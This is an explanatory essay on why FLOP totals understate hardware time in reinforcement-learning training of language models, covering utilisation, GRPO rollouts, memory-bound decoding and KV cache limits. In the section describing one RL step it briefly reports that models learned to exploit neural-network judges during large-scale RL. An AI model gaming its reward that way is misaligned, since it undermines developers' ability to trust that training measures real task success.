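# FLOPs as a measure of training compute when models learn by reinforcement learning with long contexts

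## What do FLOPs measure, and what happens in a reinforcement-learning run?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Researchers usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are additions and multiplications on numbers with a movable decimal point. They use it to rank models by scale and to estimate what a training run cost. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, most of this arithmetic has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge fixed collection. Developers then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a checking program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

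Both stages run on the same kinds of chip, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), but they do not keep those chips equally busy. A FLOP total counts only the arithmetic. Working out how much hardware a run occupied, and for how long, also requires knowing how busy the chips were, which outsiders often have to guess.

### Work, speed and utilisation

A FLOP is a single floating-point operation. FLOPs, the plural, measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. The blog guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) warns that authors use these abbreviations almost interchangeably. In its example, Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format, so it can perform at most about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in an hour.

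A chip's rated speed is a peak that assumes ideal conditions. In practice, chips wait for data from their own memory and for messages from other chips. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU), or utilisation for short, is the fraction of the peak that a run achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for language-model infrastructure, defines it as the observed model FLOP/s divided by the combined peak FLOP/s of all the chips. Model FLOPs include only the operations that the model's own mathematics requires. Engineers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, which occupies the chip without raising its MFU.

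The quantities fit together in one identity:

FLOPs = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Rearranged, it gives the time for which a run ties up hardware:

chip time = FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

People usually state chip time in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours the run occupies them, including idle time.

Suppose two jobs each need 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs and each runs on 1,000 H100s. The first reaches 40% utilisation, so it needs about 590,000 chip-hours and finishes in 25 days. The second reaches 10%, so it needs about 2.36 million chip-hours and finishes in 98 days. The second job takes four times as much hardware time to perform the same number of FLOPs. An outsider who knew only that it ran on 1,000 chips for 98 days, and who assumed 40% utilisation, would estimate four times as many FLOPs as it performed.

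### Where the rule of six comes from

Outsiders rarely need to watch the hardware to count the FLOPs of a pretraining run. A widely used rule gives them from two facts about the model:

pretraining FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the word fragments that software splits text into. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens works out to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, the figure in the example above.

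*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of six. Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer, the standard design for language models, consists of multiplying one table of numbers by another. Multiplying a batch of *n* tokens, each represented by *p* numbers, by a table of weights with *p* rows and *m* columns gives a result with *n* × *m* entries. Each entry takes *p* multiplications and about *p* additions, so the whole calculation takes about 2*npm* FLOPs. Since the table holds *pm* parameters, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token.

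Training then runs a backward pass to find out how to change the weights. For each table, the chip computes how the prediction error would change if each weight changed, which takes another 2*npm* FLOPs. It also computes how the error would change if the table's inputs changed, because the calculation for the previous layer uses that result, and this takes 2*npm* more. So the backward pass takes 4*npm* FLOPs, compared with 2*npm* for the forward pass.

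Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train notable AI models, tested a small network and found that the two-to-one ratio held for every layer except the first. The first layer takes the same number of FLOPs in both directions because it has no earlier layer to pass results back to. This exception makes little difference in a network with dozens of layers.

The rule needs care in two cases, both common in current models. One is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights ("experts") and the model sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the rule should count only the active parameters, those that a given token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate its FLOPs about eighteenfold.

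The other case is long text. In the attention step, a transformer compares each token with the other tokens in its context, which is all the text it is currently working with. The arithmetic for these comparisons grows with the square of the context length, and the rule of six leaves it out. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of omitted to counted work as *T*/8*D*, where *T* is the context length in tokens and *D* is the model's width, or how many numbers it uses to represent each token. For a width of about 8,000, the two are equal at roughly 64,000 tokens, so the rule counts only half the arithmetic. At a few thousand tokens, the rule misses only a few per cent. For years this omission was safe to ignore in pretraining, but it often matters in RL on long tasks.

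### Counting from the model and counting from the hardware

EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, writes the rule of six and the hardware identity as a single equation, in which the combined actual speed of the chips multiplied by the training time equals six times parameters times tokens. One can therefore estimate a run's compute from either side of the equation, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, describes both approaches.

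The first method counts operations from the architecture and the data, without using any information about the hardware. For the transformer in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, Epoch AI adds up the operations in each layer and gets about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token for a forward pass. It multiplies this by three to include the backward pass, then by 25,000 tokens per batch and 300,000 batches, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

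The second method estimates FLOPs from hardware use. OpenAI reported that the largest version of ImageGPT, a 2020 model that generates images, took roughly 2,500 days of work on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI multiplies those chip-days by 86,400 seconds per day, the V100's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. OpenAI did not state the number format, so Epoch AI also assumes the 16-bit one, and the chip's peak speed depends on the format.

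Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware-based estimates usually rely on a guess about utilisation. It gives 30 to 50% as typical for large distributed training runs. A wrong guess within that range changes the estimate by a factor of at most about 1.7, while Epoch AI's highest confidence grade allows an error of a factor of three in either direction. As long as almost all training had utilisation in this range, a FLOP total was a reasonable proxy for hardware use.

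Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so the peak speed in the identity has to match the number format in use. Epoch AI doesn't correct for precision when it adds up FLOPs. RL runs often use different formats for writing answers and for learning from them, commonly 8-bit and 16-bit numbers respectively, so a single total can mix faster, less precise operations with slower, more precise ones.

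### One step of reinforcement learning

Pretraining repeats a forward and a backward pass over existing text. An RL run has to generate its training text first. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides an open-source RL system into three parts. The generator is the chips and software that write answers. The environment gives feedback on those answers, for instance by running the model's code against tests on a sealed-off computer. The trainer computes changes to the weights and applies them.

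For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the settings of the run that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This model went straight from pretraining into RL on mathematics, programming, science and logic problems. A training step worked as follows.

The system drew 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, which gave 512 rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any use of tools. Each could run to 32,768 tokens, and the developers later doubled the limit to 65,536.

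Simple programs then scored the rollouts, rewarding mathematics answers that matched the known result and code that passed its tests. The developers avoided neural-network judges for these problems because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale RL.

The trainer then ran forward and backward passes over the 512 scored rollouts and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Finally, the generator received the new weights and began generating again. DeepSeek's generator produced 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 updates, so it did not need new weights after each update. The run lasted 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million answers.

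Developers cannot simply train on those answers over and over, as they might with a library of documents. Every update changes the model, so old rollouts no longer show what the current model would do, and the system has to generate new ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the cost of RL to this need for new rollouts. It splits the time of a step into four phases: generating rollouts, scoring them, updating the weights, and sending the updated weights back to the generator.

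Those phases can follow one another or overlap. In synchronous RL, the trainer waits until the whole batch of rollouts is complete. In asynchronous RL, generation and training run at the same time, which shortens the waiting, but some rollouts come from an earlier version of the model than the one being trained. Staleness is the number of updates between the two versions.

System designers also choose whether the phases share chips. DeepSeek's software moved each model out of the chips' memory after its phase to make room for the next. Large asynchronous systems run generation and training on separate machines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a mixture-of-experts language model, describes twelve RL jobs that together processed more than 80 million rollouts. The jobs were configured with up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generation. If those maxima belong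 to the same job, it had about 4.5 generation GPUs for each training GPU.

### Why each prompt needs many rollouts

Much of that generation is needed to produce the learning signal. A score of 1 for a correct answer means little by itself, because the model might earn it every time on an easy question but only rarely on a hard one. The trainer therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model normally does on that question.

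An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), obtains the baseline from a second neural network, usually about as large as the model itself, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group becomes the baseline. For each answer the trainer computes an advantage:

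advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

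If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, although the chips have done all the computation needed to generate the answers.

This is why the number of rollouts matters. If a model solves a task one time in ten and its attempts are independent, a group of two gives no signal 82% of the time. That falls to 43% with 8 rollouts, 19% with 16, and about 0.1% with 64. Hard tasks, from which a capable model has most to learn, need the largest groups. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. Chen and colleagues say that groups of 8 or 16 are usual, and that developers may go to 64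 for difficult tasks such as writing low-level GPU code. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, give a range from a few attempts per question to hundreds.

Answers have also grown longer. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question with a limit of 1,024 tokens each, for a maximum of about 65,000 tokens per question. The later stage of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run used only 16 answers per question, but its limit of 65,536 tokens each raised the maximum to about a million, a sixteenfold increase within a year. The average answer was shorter than these limits.

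### Reading text and writing it

Generating text puts a different load on a chip than pretraining does. When a model reads existing text, the chip can process all the tokens at once, which engineers call prefill. The speed of prefill, like that of pretraining, usually depends on how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

In decoding, a model generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV ("key-value") cache and reads them again for each new token. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* explains that memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, therefore tends to limit decoding speed, leaving much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

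RL involves a great deal of decoding, though the share of time it takes depends on the workload. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements of synchronous runs, in which generating rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of each step's time. In their own test, which used shorter answers modelled on everyday use, the share was 49%, rising to 58% when they lengthened the reasoning.

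Utilisation during this time is less certain. In an analysis of what developers spend on training, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL, because RL consists largely of generation. Its methods page gives a higher range for pretraining, 30 to 50%. Under the assumptions in the spending analysis, an RL FLOP could need anywhere from three-quarters of the chip time of a pretraining FLOP to seven times as much.

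*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends the rule of six to RL by counting generation and weight updates separately. The result is still a count of operations, which does not show how long the chips took to perform them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a training run uses 10²⁴ FLOPs on H100s, and that utilisation is 40% in pretraining and 10% in RL.

| Share of FLOPs in RL | Total chip-hours | Share of chip time in RL |
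|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 million | 0% |
| 20% | 1.12 million | 50% |
| 50% | 1.76 million | 80% |

The FLOP total is the same in every row of the table, but the hardware time varies by a factor of 2.5. When RL accounts for a fifth of the arithmetic, it takes up half of the chip time. Someone who knew how the arithmetic was split between RL and the rest of training, and the utilisation rate of each, could easily calculate the hardware time from the FLOP total. Without that information, the total is compatible with any row. The claim to test is therefore that hardware use can't be inferred from a FLOP total when a large and unknown share of the total comes from work at low utilisation.

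## Why does generating text with a long context leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused?

Decoding makes up much of the low-utilisation work in an RL run. In a 2026 blackboard lecture with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, who worked on Google's AI chips and now runs the chip start-up MatX, gives a short calculation that shows why decoding leaves arithmetic capacity unused. To write one more token, a chip has to do some arithmetic and read some data from its memory. It does both at the same time, so the step takes as long as the slower of the two, which is usually the reading.

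### The two equations

A group of chips decodes many texts, called sequences, at once. These sequences form a batch, and each step adds one token to every sequence.

compute time = B(2N + aL) ÷ F

memory time = (W + BLk) ÷ M

step time = the larger of the two

The letters stand for:

- B: the number of sequences in the batch
- N: the model's active parameters
- L: the context length of each sequence, in tokens
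- a: the FLOPs that attention takes per token of context
- k: the bytes of KV cache per token of context
- W: the bytes that the weights occupy
- F: the peak FLOP/s of the chips
- M: their memory bandwidth, in bytes per second

The first equation counts arithmetic, which for each new token is the usual 2 FLOPs per active parameter plus *a* FLOPs of attention per token of context. The second equation counts bytes read from memory. The chips read the weights once per step, however many sequences share them, but read a separate KV cache for each sequence. Pope treats both times as lower bounds because real chips fall short of their rated speeds.

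Pope also leaves out the *aL* term, which he considers small. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, keeps it and derives exact expressions for *a* and *k*. Attention runs in several parallel "heads". For each earlier token, a head multiplies its query, a short list of numbers describing what the new token is looking for, by a stored key, which gives a relevance score. It then adds a stored value to a running total in proportion to that score. If each list holds *d* numbers, the score takes about 2*d* FLOPs and the running total another 2*d*. Therefore:

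a = 4 × layers × query heads × d

k = 2 × layers × key-value heads × d × bytes per number

Most current models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one stored key and value. These models therefore read fewer bytes for the same amount of arithmetic.

### What a large batch achieves

When a model that uses all its weights for every token generates a single sequence with a short context, each 16-bit parameter takes 2 bytes to read and needs only 2 FLOPs, or one FLOP per byte. An H100 can perform 295 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte, so Singh puts its utilisation in this case at 1/295, or about 0.3%. Generating a second sequence at the same time doubles the arithmetic without adding any weight reading. At about 295 sequences, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights.

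Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. The tokens in a big batch go to many different experts, so the chips read nearly all the weights at every step, although each token uses only a small part of them. The batch that balances weight reading against arithmetic is therefore larger by the ratio of total to active parameters. Pope says the chips' ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth has stayed near 300 over several generations, so the rule of thumb is a batch of 300 times the parameter ratio. For DeepSeek's design he uses a parameter ratio of 8 and gets a batch of more than 2,000 sequences. DeepSeek-V3's full parameter counts give a ratio of 18 and a batch of about 5,400.

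vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a deployment guide from the developers of a widely used program for running language models, includes measurements of this effect. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active. The test used eight chips, prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Going from 1 request at a time to 128 raised the total throughput per chip twentyfold, from 108 to 2,170 tokens per second, while the speed for each user fell from 101 to 18 tokens per second. Most of the tokens in the total belong to the prompts, so the gain for decoding alone may differ.

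Slow generation of individual sequences matters less in an RL run than in a chatbot, because no user is waiting for the text. If the weights were the only thing in memory, developers could enlarge the batch until the chips were busy.

### The ceiling that no batch size removes

Each additional sequence also brings a cache to read. As the batch grows, the weights become a negligible part of the traffic, and both the compute time and the memory time grow in proportion to B. B then cancels, and utilisation approaches a limit:

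highest utilisation = (2N + aL)M ÷ (LkF)

If the formula gives more than 1, arithmetic is the bottleneck and the chip can in principle be fully busy. Otherwise, the result is a ceiling, and utilisation at any batch size equals that ceiling multiplied by the caches' share of all bytes read. If half of those bytes are weights, for example, utilisation is half the ceiling.

Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, serves as an example. NVIDIA's model card, *Qwen3-235B-A22B* (2025), lists 94 layers, 64 query heads, 4 key-value heads, and 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. The calculation also needs *d*, which Qwen3 models do not set by the common rule of dividing the model's width by the number of query heads. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) gives 128 for all seven Qwen3 models in its comparison, including a smaller mixture-of-experts model for which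 the rule would give 64. The example assumes that *d* is also 128 for the 235-billion-parameter model and that the cache uses 16-bit numbers.

NVIDIA rates its H200 chip, for example, at 4.8 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. According to a footnote in AceCloud's *Nvidia H200 GPU Datasheet* (2026), the arithmetic figure is "with sparsity", a mode that doubles the nominal speed by skipping zeros. Ordinary language models don't use this mode, so the relevant peak is half that, about 990 trillion FLOP/s.

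At a context of 32,000 tokens, the numbers for one new token in one sequence are:

- The cache takes 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes per token of context, or 6.2 GB in all.
- Reading 6.2 GB takes 1.28 milliseconds, in which the chip could perform about 1,270 billion FLOPs.
- The weights need 2 × 22 billion = 44 billion FLOPs.
- Attention needs 4 × 94 × 64 × 128 ≈ 3.1 million FLOPs per token of context, or 99 billion in all.

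The weights alone would use 3.5% of the available arithmetic. With attention included, the figure is 11%.

The chip spends the same 1.28 milliseconds under either counting convention, so the choice affects only the number of FLOPs counted for the token. Counting the usual two FLOPs per active parameter gives a utilization of 3.5%, and counting every operation in the model's mathematics gives 11%. A comparison with pretraining has to use the same convention for both.

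Pope ignores attention on the grounds that it becomes noticeable only at contexts of millions of tokens. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, attention requires as much arithmetic as the weights do at about 14,000 tokens. The figures differ because Qwen3 runs full attention in all 94 layers and has only 22 billion active parameters, while Pope has in mind a model with perhaps 100 billion active parameters and a far smaller cache.

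That difference also has a large effect on the ceiling. Pope infers the cache size of Gemini 3.1, a leading proprietary model, from its prices. Google charges 50% more when a request exceeds 200,000 tokens, and he guesses that memory time overtakes compute time at about that length. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, that implies a cache of only about 2 kilobytes per token. Qwen3-235B-A22B stores nearly a hundred times as much, and on an H200 its memory time overtakes its compute time at about 1,200 tokens. Pope thinks 2 kilobytes is plausible, if a little small, for a model that shares one cache across many layers. His estimate depends on a price list and a guessed parameter count, but it shows that the 11% figure can't simply be applied to models whose designs are secret.

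### Long contexts also fill the memory

The ceiling assumes an unlimited batch, but a chip has to hold every sequence's cache. The H200 has 141 GB of memory. Eight of them, the usual number in one server, have 1,128 GB, and Qwen3-235B-A22B's weights take up 470 GB of that in a 16-bit format. Even if the caches could use all the rest, this is what the formulas give:

| Context per sequence (tokens) | Cache per sequence | Sequences that fit | Ceiling, weights only | Ceiling, with attention | Utilisation with memory full, with attention |
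|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.8 GB | 854 | 27.7% | 35.5% | 20.7% |
| 16,000 | 3.1 GB | 213 | 6.9% | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| 32,000 | 6.2 GB | 106 | 3.5% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 128,000 | 24.6 GB | 26 | 0.9% | 8.6% | 5.0% |

With its memory full, the server reads all 1,128 GB at each step, which takes 29 milliseconds whatever the context length. Pope calls this the drain time of the memory and puts it at roughly 20 milliseconds across many generations of chip. At 29 milliseconds per step, each sequence gains about 34 tokens per second in every row of the table, but at 32,000 tokens of context the server generates an eighth as many sequences at once as at 4,000. Each token therefore takes eight times as much chip time at 32,000, while a count of two FLOPs per active parameter gives the same total at both lengths and a full count gives only about 2.5 times as many FLOPs at the longer one.

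The context grows during a rollout, so the relevant figure is the average context length during generation. A rollout that starts from a brief prompt and ends at 32,000 tokens averages about 16,000 tokens, which corresponds to the second row.

vLLM's guide shows the same squeeze on a real system. Its 70 GiB of cache space holds 506 requests when each can reach about 9,000 tokens, and only 25 when each can reach 262,000.

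In NVIDIA's *Qwen3-235B-A22B* pretraining benchmarks from August 2026, 256 GB200 chips each sustained 1,084 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic on sequences of 4,096 tokens. If the GB200 has the same peak as the closely related B200, which Singh lists at 4,500 trillion, this is about 24% of peak. For decoding on a B200 at 32,000 tokens, the formula gives a ceiling of 8%, about a third of what pretraining achieved in practice. The ceiling is lower on the B200 than on the H200 because the newer chip gained more arithmetic speed than bandwidth.

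### How well does the model match measurements?

Singh applies the same reasoning to Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, at 128,000 tokens of context. Its decoding performs at most 11.3 FLOPs per byte read at any batch size, while a B200 can perform 281 in the time it takes to read a byte, so utilisation cannot exceed 4%. These figures, like those for Qwen3 above, are calculated from specifications. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that bandwidth limits attention during generation at any batch size.

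The best experimental evidence comes from Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RollArt*, a system for training models on multi-step tasks. They ran the same RL rollouts on two sets of chips that cost about the same: two H800s, each with 989.5 trillion FLOP/s and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and six H20s, each with 148 trillion FLOP/s and 4 TB/s. Together, the H20s had less than half the arithmetic speed of the H800s but about 3.6 times the memory bandwidth. On mathematics problems, where an 8-billion-parameter model wrote long chains of reasoning, the H20s needed 49 to 79% of the H800s' time. If arithmetic had been the bottleneck, they would have taken more than twice as long.

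On the game FrozenLake, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% of the H20s' time. Each game takes 20 to 100 turns, and the model has to process new observations at every turn, so prefill makes up more of the work. Gao and colleagues report that agent tasks in their production clusters fall into two clear groups, those with fewer than 5 turns and those with more than 10. The low-utilisation argument applies mainly to tasks with fewer than 5 turns.

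*The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) tested the effect of batch size on a single H20, with Qwen3-4B limited to an average of 2,048 cache entries per head, whatever the length of the text. At 16,000 tokens of context, raising the batch from 1 to 32 increased throughput from 53 to 686 tokens per second. With the full cache, throughput stayed comparatively flat because the chip had to read a separate history for each added sequence. The test used a small model on one chip, and software overhead also affected the results.

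Real systems can also use less than their full memory bandwidth. *Accelerating LLM Inference Throughput via Asynchronous KV Cache Prefetching* (2025) profiled one of vLLM's attention routines and found that it used 47% of the available memory bandwidth and 23% of the arithmetic capacity. A chip that reads memory at half its rated speed reaches only half the utilisation that the formula predicts.

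Prices are rougher evidence. Patel and Pope note that providers commonly charge three to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. If prices follow costs, decoding a token ties up several times as much hardware as reading one, but providers may also charge more because customers will pay it. In a separate estimate of how developers divide their budgets, Pope guesses that generation is about 30% as efficient as training.

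### An estimate for a model with two trillion parameters

An estimate from a 2025 online discussion of RL compute assumes a model closer in size to the largest ones, with 2 trillion parameters, 250 billion of them active, running on 32 H200s in four servers. The weights take 2 TB in an 8-bit format, which leaves enough memory for about 200 sequences with 10 GB of cache each.

Reading a full memory takes about 25 milliseconds. Each server holds a quarter of the model, and a token must pass through all four servers in turn, so a step takes about 100 milliseconds and each sequence gets 10 tokens per second. The estimate then adds speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them all in one step. If four tokens per step pass the check, each sequence gets 40 tokens per second. The 200 sequences together get 8,000 tokens per second, which at 2 × 250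 billion FLOPs per token comes to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The 32 chips have a peak of about 32 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so utilisation is 12%, compared with the 40% that the estimate assumes for pretraining. Without speculative decoding it would be 3%.

Including the arithmetic of attention would raise the estimate. The estimate also compares 8-bit weights with the chips' 16-bit peak, and using the 8-bit peak would halve it to 6%. It assumes that four tokens are accepted per step, which is optimistic for text that is hard to predict. The four servers take turns, so three are always idle. Splitting the 200 sequences into four groups that follow one another would keep all the servers busy. Throughput would rise by about half, even though the servers would have to read the weights four times per round.

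We can check the figure with the two equations. With 10 GB of cache per sequence and 250 billion active parameters, the ceiling without speculative decoding is 24%, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3-235B-A22B calculated the same way. The ceiling is higher because the larger model does more than ten times as much arithmetic per token. Half of the memory traffic is weights, so the chips would reach 12% if all 32 could work in parallel. Making the servers take turns cuts that by a factor of four, and speculative decoding brings it back to 12%.

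The same discussion considered the objection that a large enough batch should keep the chips as busy as in pretraining. Without speculative decoding, that would take 8,000 to 32,000 sequences, whose 80 to 320 TB of cache would fill about 70 to 290 servers. Tokens would have to travel between servers to reach their experts, with an estimated delay of about 200 milliseconds per token. At that speed, a rollout of 50,000 tokens takes nearly three hours, and a three-month run would fit only about 800 rounds of generation. Even then, reading the caches would limit utilisation to the 24% ceiling.

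### What speeds decoding up

**Speculative decoding** reads the weights and the cache once for several tokens. Checking *s* tokens per step multiplies the compute time by *s* but hardly changes the memory time, so the ceiling on utilization rises by a factor of *s*. For Qwen3-235B-A22B at 32,000 tokens, checking four tokens at a time would raise it from 11% to 45%. But the model discards wrong guesses, so if it keeps three of every four tokens, it performs a third more FLOPs per token of finished text. Speculative decoding can therefore reduce a run's chip time while increasing its FLOPs.

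Tokens are unusually easy to guess in RL. He, Li and colleagues (2025) observed in *History Rhymes* that a run typically returns to the same prompts 50 to 100 times, and that 75 to 95% of the tokens in a new answer also appear in reusable stretches of the model's previous answer to the same prompt. Their system uses the old answers as drafts, which, together with better scheduling, made RL training up to 2.6 times faster.

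The gain from guessing tokens ahead shrinks when memory is no longer the bottleneck. In vLLM's tests, guessing three tokens ahead gave each user about 2.3 times the speed. Guessing one token ahead gained 3% with a single request, but it lowered throughput by 9% at 128 requests and 23% at 256, because the chips were short of arithmetic capacity at those batch sizes. The model in those tests uses full attention in only 23 of its 92 layers, and the contexts were about 9,000 tokens long, so the cache was small. Large batches can therefore make decoding compute-bound when the cache is small enough.

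**Compressed or sparse attention** shrinks the cache or reduces how much of it the chip reads. Singh calculates that the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token for Llama-3-70B and 69,120 for DeepSeek-V2, which stores a compressed summary in place of full keys and values. Hybrid designs replace most attention layers with layers that keep a fixed amount of state. Qwen3.6-27B has full attention in 16 of its 64 layers, and *Minima-KV* (2026) gives the model's cache as 65,536 bytes per token, a quarter of what it would need with full attention in every layer. Dropping attention layers lowers *a* and *k* by the same factor, so the attention part of the ceiling stays the same and only the part from the weights grows. If Qwen3-235B-A22B kept full attention in a quarter of its layers, its ceiling at 32,000 tokens would rise from 11% to 22%.

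Other methods delete cache entries that seem unimportant. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that decoding ran 3.1 times as fast when Qwen3-14B wrote 16,000 tokens with 2,048 entries kept. However, the model may later need an entry that was deleted. According to Singh, quality can collapse abruptly on tasks whose answers depend on arbitrary earlier passages. Pope expects a similar limit for sparse attention. Context lengths have stayed around 100,000 to 200,000 tokens for a year or two, which he takes as a sign that the memory problem remains unsolved.

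**Lower-precision caches** reduce the bytes per number in *k*. An 8-bit cache doubles the utilisation ceiling if the arithmetic stays in 16 bits. If the arithmetic also moves to 8 bits, the chip's peak doubles too, so utilisation stays the same even though tokens come out twice as fast. The benefit depends heavily on batch size. For Llama-3-70B at 128,000 tokens, Singh calculates that shrinking the cache eightfold speeds up decoding by 1.25 times with one sequence and by 4.8 times with 32, because with one sequence the weights account for most of the traffic.

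Developers can shrink the weights instead. LMSYS (2026), a research organisation that works on open-source serving software, describes generating RL rollouts with the experts of a mixture-of-experts model stored in 4 bits. The experts account for 97.8% of DeepSeek-V3's parameters. This does not change *k* or the ceiling, but it brings the chips closer to the ceiling, because weights make up less of the memory traffic and more sequences fit in memory. In the eight-chip example above, 4-bit weights would make room for about 164 sequences at 32,000 tokens, up from 106, and raise utilisation from 6.5% to 10%.

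**Prefix caching** stores the cache of a shared opening, such as a question common to 16 rollouts, and reuses it. This avoids repeating the prefill arithmetic and, if the sequences share one copy, saves some memory. It doesn't reduce the amount of cache read during decoding, because each sequence still has to attend to the whole prefix at every step.

Systems often store these caches in cheaper memory outside the chip, and the connection to that memory then becomes the bottleneck. At the 64 GB/s that Singh gives for a standard link, moving a 6.2 GB cache takes about a tenth of a second, as long as several decoding steps. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), whose analysis includes Qwen3-235B-A22B, found that faster chips reach this bottleneck sooner because their arithmetic speed has grown more than the bandwidth of their links.

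**Larger linked groups of chips** raise F and M by the same factor, so the ceiling does not change. They help because one copy of the weights can serve many more sequences, and because tokens no longer have to cross slow connections between servers to reach their experts. According to Pope, connections between racks are about an eighth as fast as those within a rack. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates that the largest models of late 2025 needed several terabytes of memory per linked group to run efficiently. Groups of eight H100, H200 or B200 chips have 0.6 to 1.4 TB, while NVIDIA's newer 72-chip racks have 14 to 20 TB. If 72 H200s could work as one group, Qwen3-235B-A22B would reach 10.7% at 32,000 tokens, close to its 11.2% ceiling.

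**Using separate chips for prefill and decoding** changes the ratio of M to F. An H20 can perform only 37 FLOPs in the time it takes to read a byte, compared with 206 for an H200. By the formula, decoding with Qwen3-235B-A22B at 32,000 tokens could keep an H20 up to 62% busy. This percentage is higher than an H200's because the H20 has less arithmetic capacity. The H20 would still produce fewer tokens, because it has less bandwidth (4 TB/s, compared with 4.8). Gao and colleagues list it at about a third of the price of an H800.

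## How much hardware time is lost to waiting and to discarded attempts?

The generator gets near its decoding ceiling only while it has enough rollouts to fill its memory. In RL it runs short in every round, because some rollouts take many times longer than others and a synchronous trainer needs the whole batch before it can start. Many chips are then idle or nearly idle, which adds chip-hours to the run but few or no FLOPs. Developers can cut the waiting by abandoning slow rollouts, but those rollouts have already added both chip-hours and FLOPs, and the model learns nothing from them.

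### One long rollout holds up the batch

RL needs a group of rollouts for each prompt to get a learning signal. A group usually has 8 to 16 rollouts, though *Seer* (Qin, He et al., 2025) cites research that uses 512 or more. A batch can therefore hold hundreds of rollouts, and nobody knows in advance how long each will be.

Most answers are short, but a few are extremely long. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and tasks judged by a second model. Three-quarters of the answers had at most about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token limit, 25 to 32 times the median. In *BatchGen*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the longest output in a production trace for DeepSeek-R1 was 9.2 times as long as the one at the 95th percentile. Lengths also change as the model learns. In work by He and colleagues, the average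 answer of a 32-billion-parameter model grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens within 320 training steps.

Tasks that involve tools vary just as widely in duration. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a median rollout time of about 12 minutes for the run that trained Beam. About 2% of rollouts took more than an hour, and roughly one training step in five included at least one rollout that took more than six hours.

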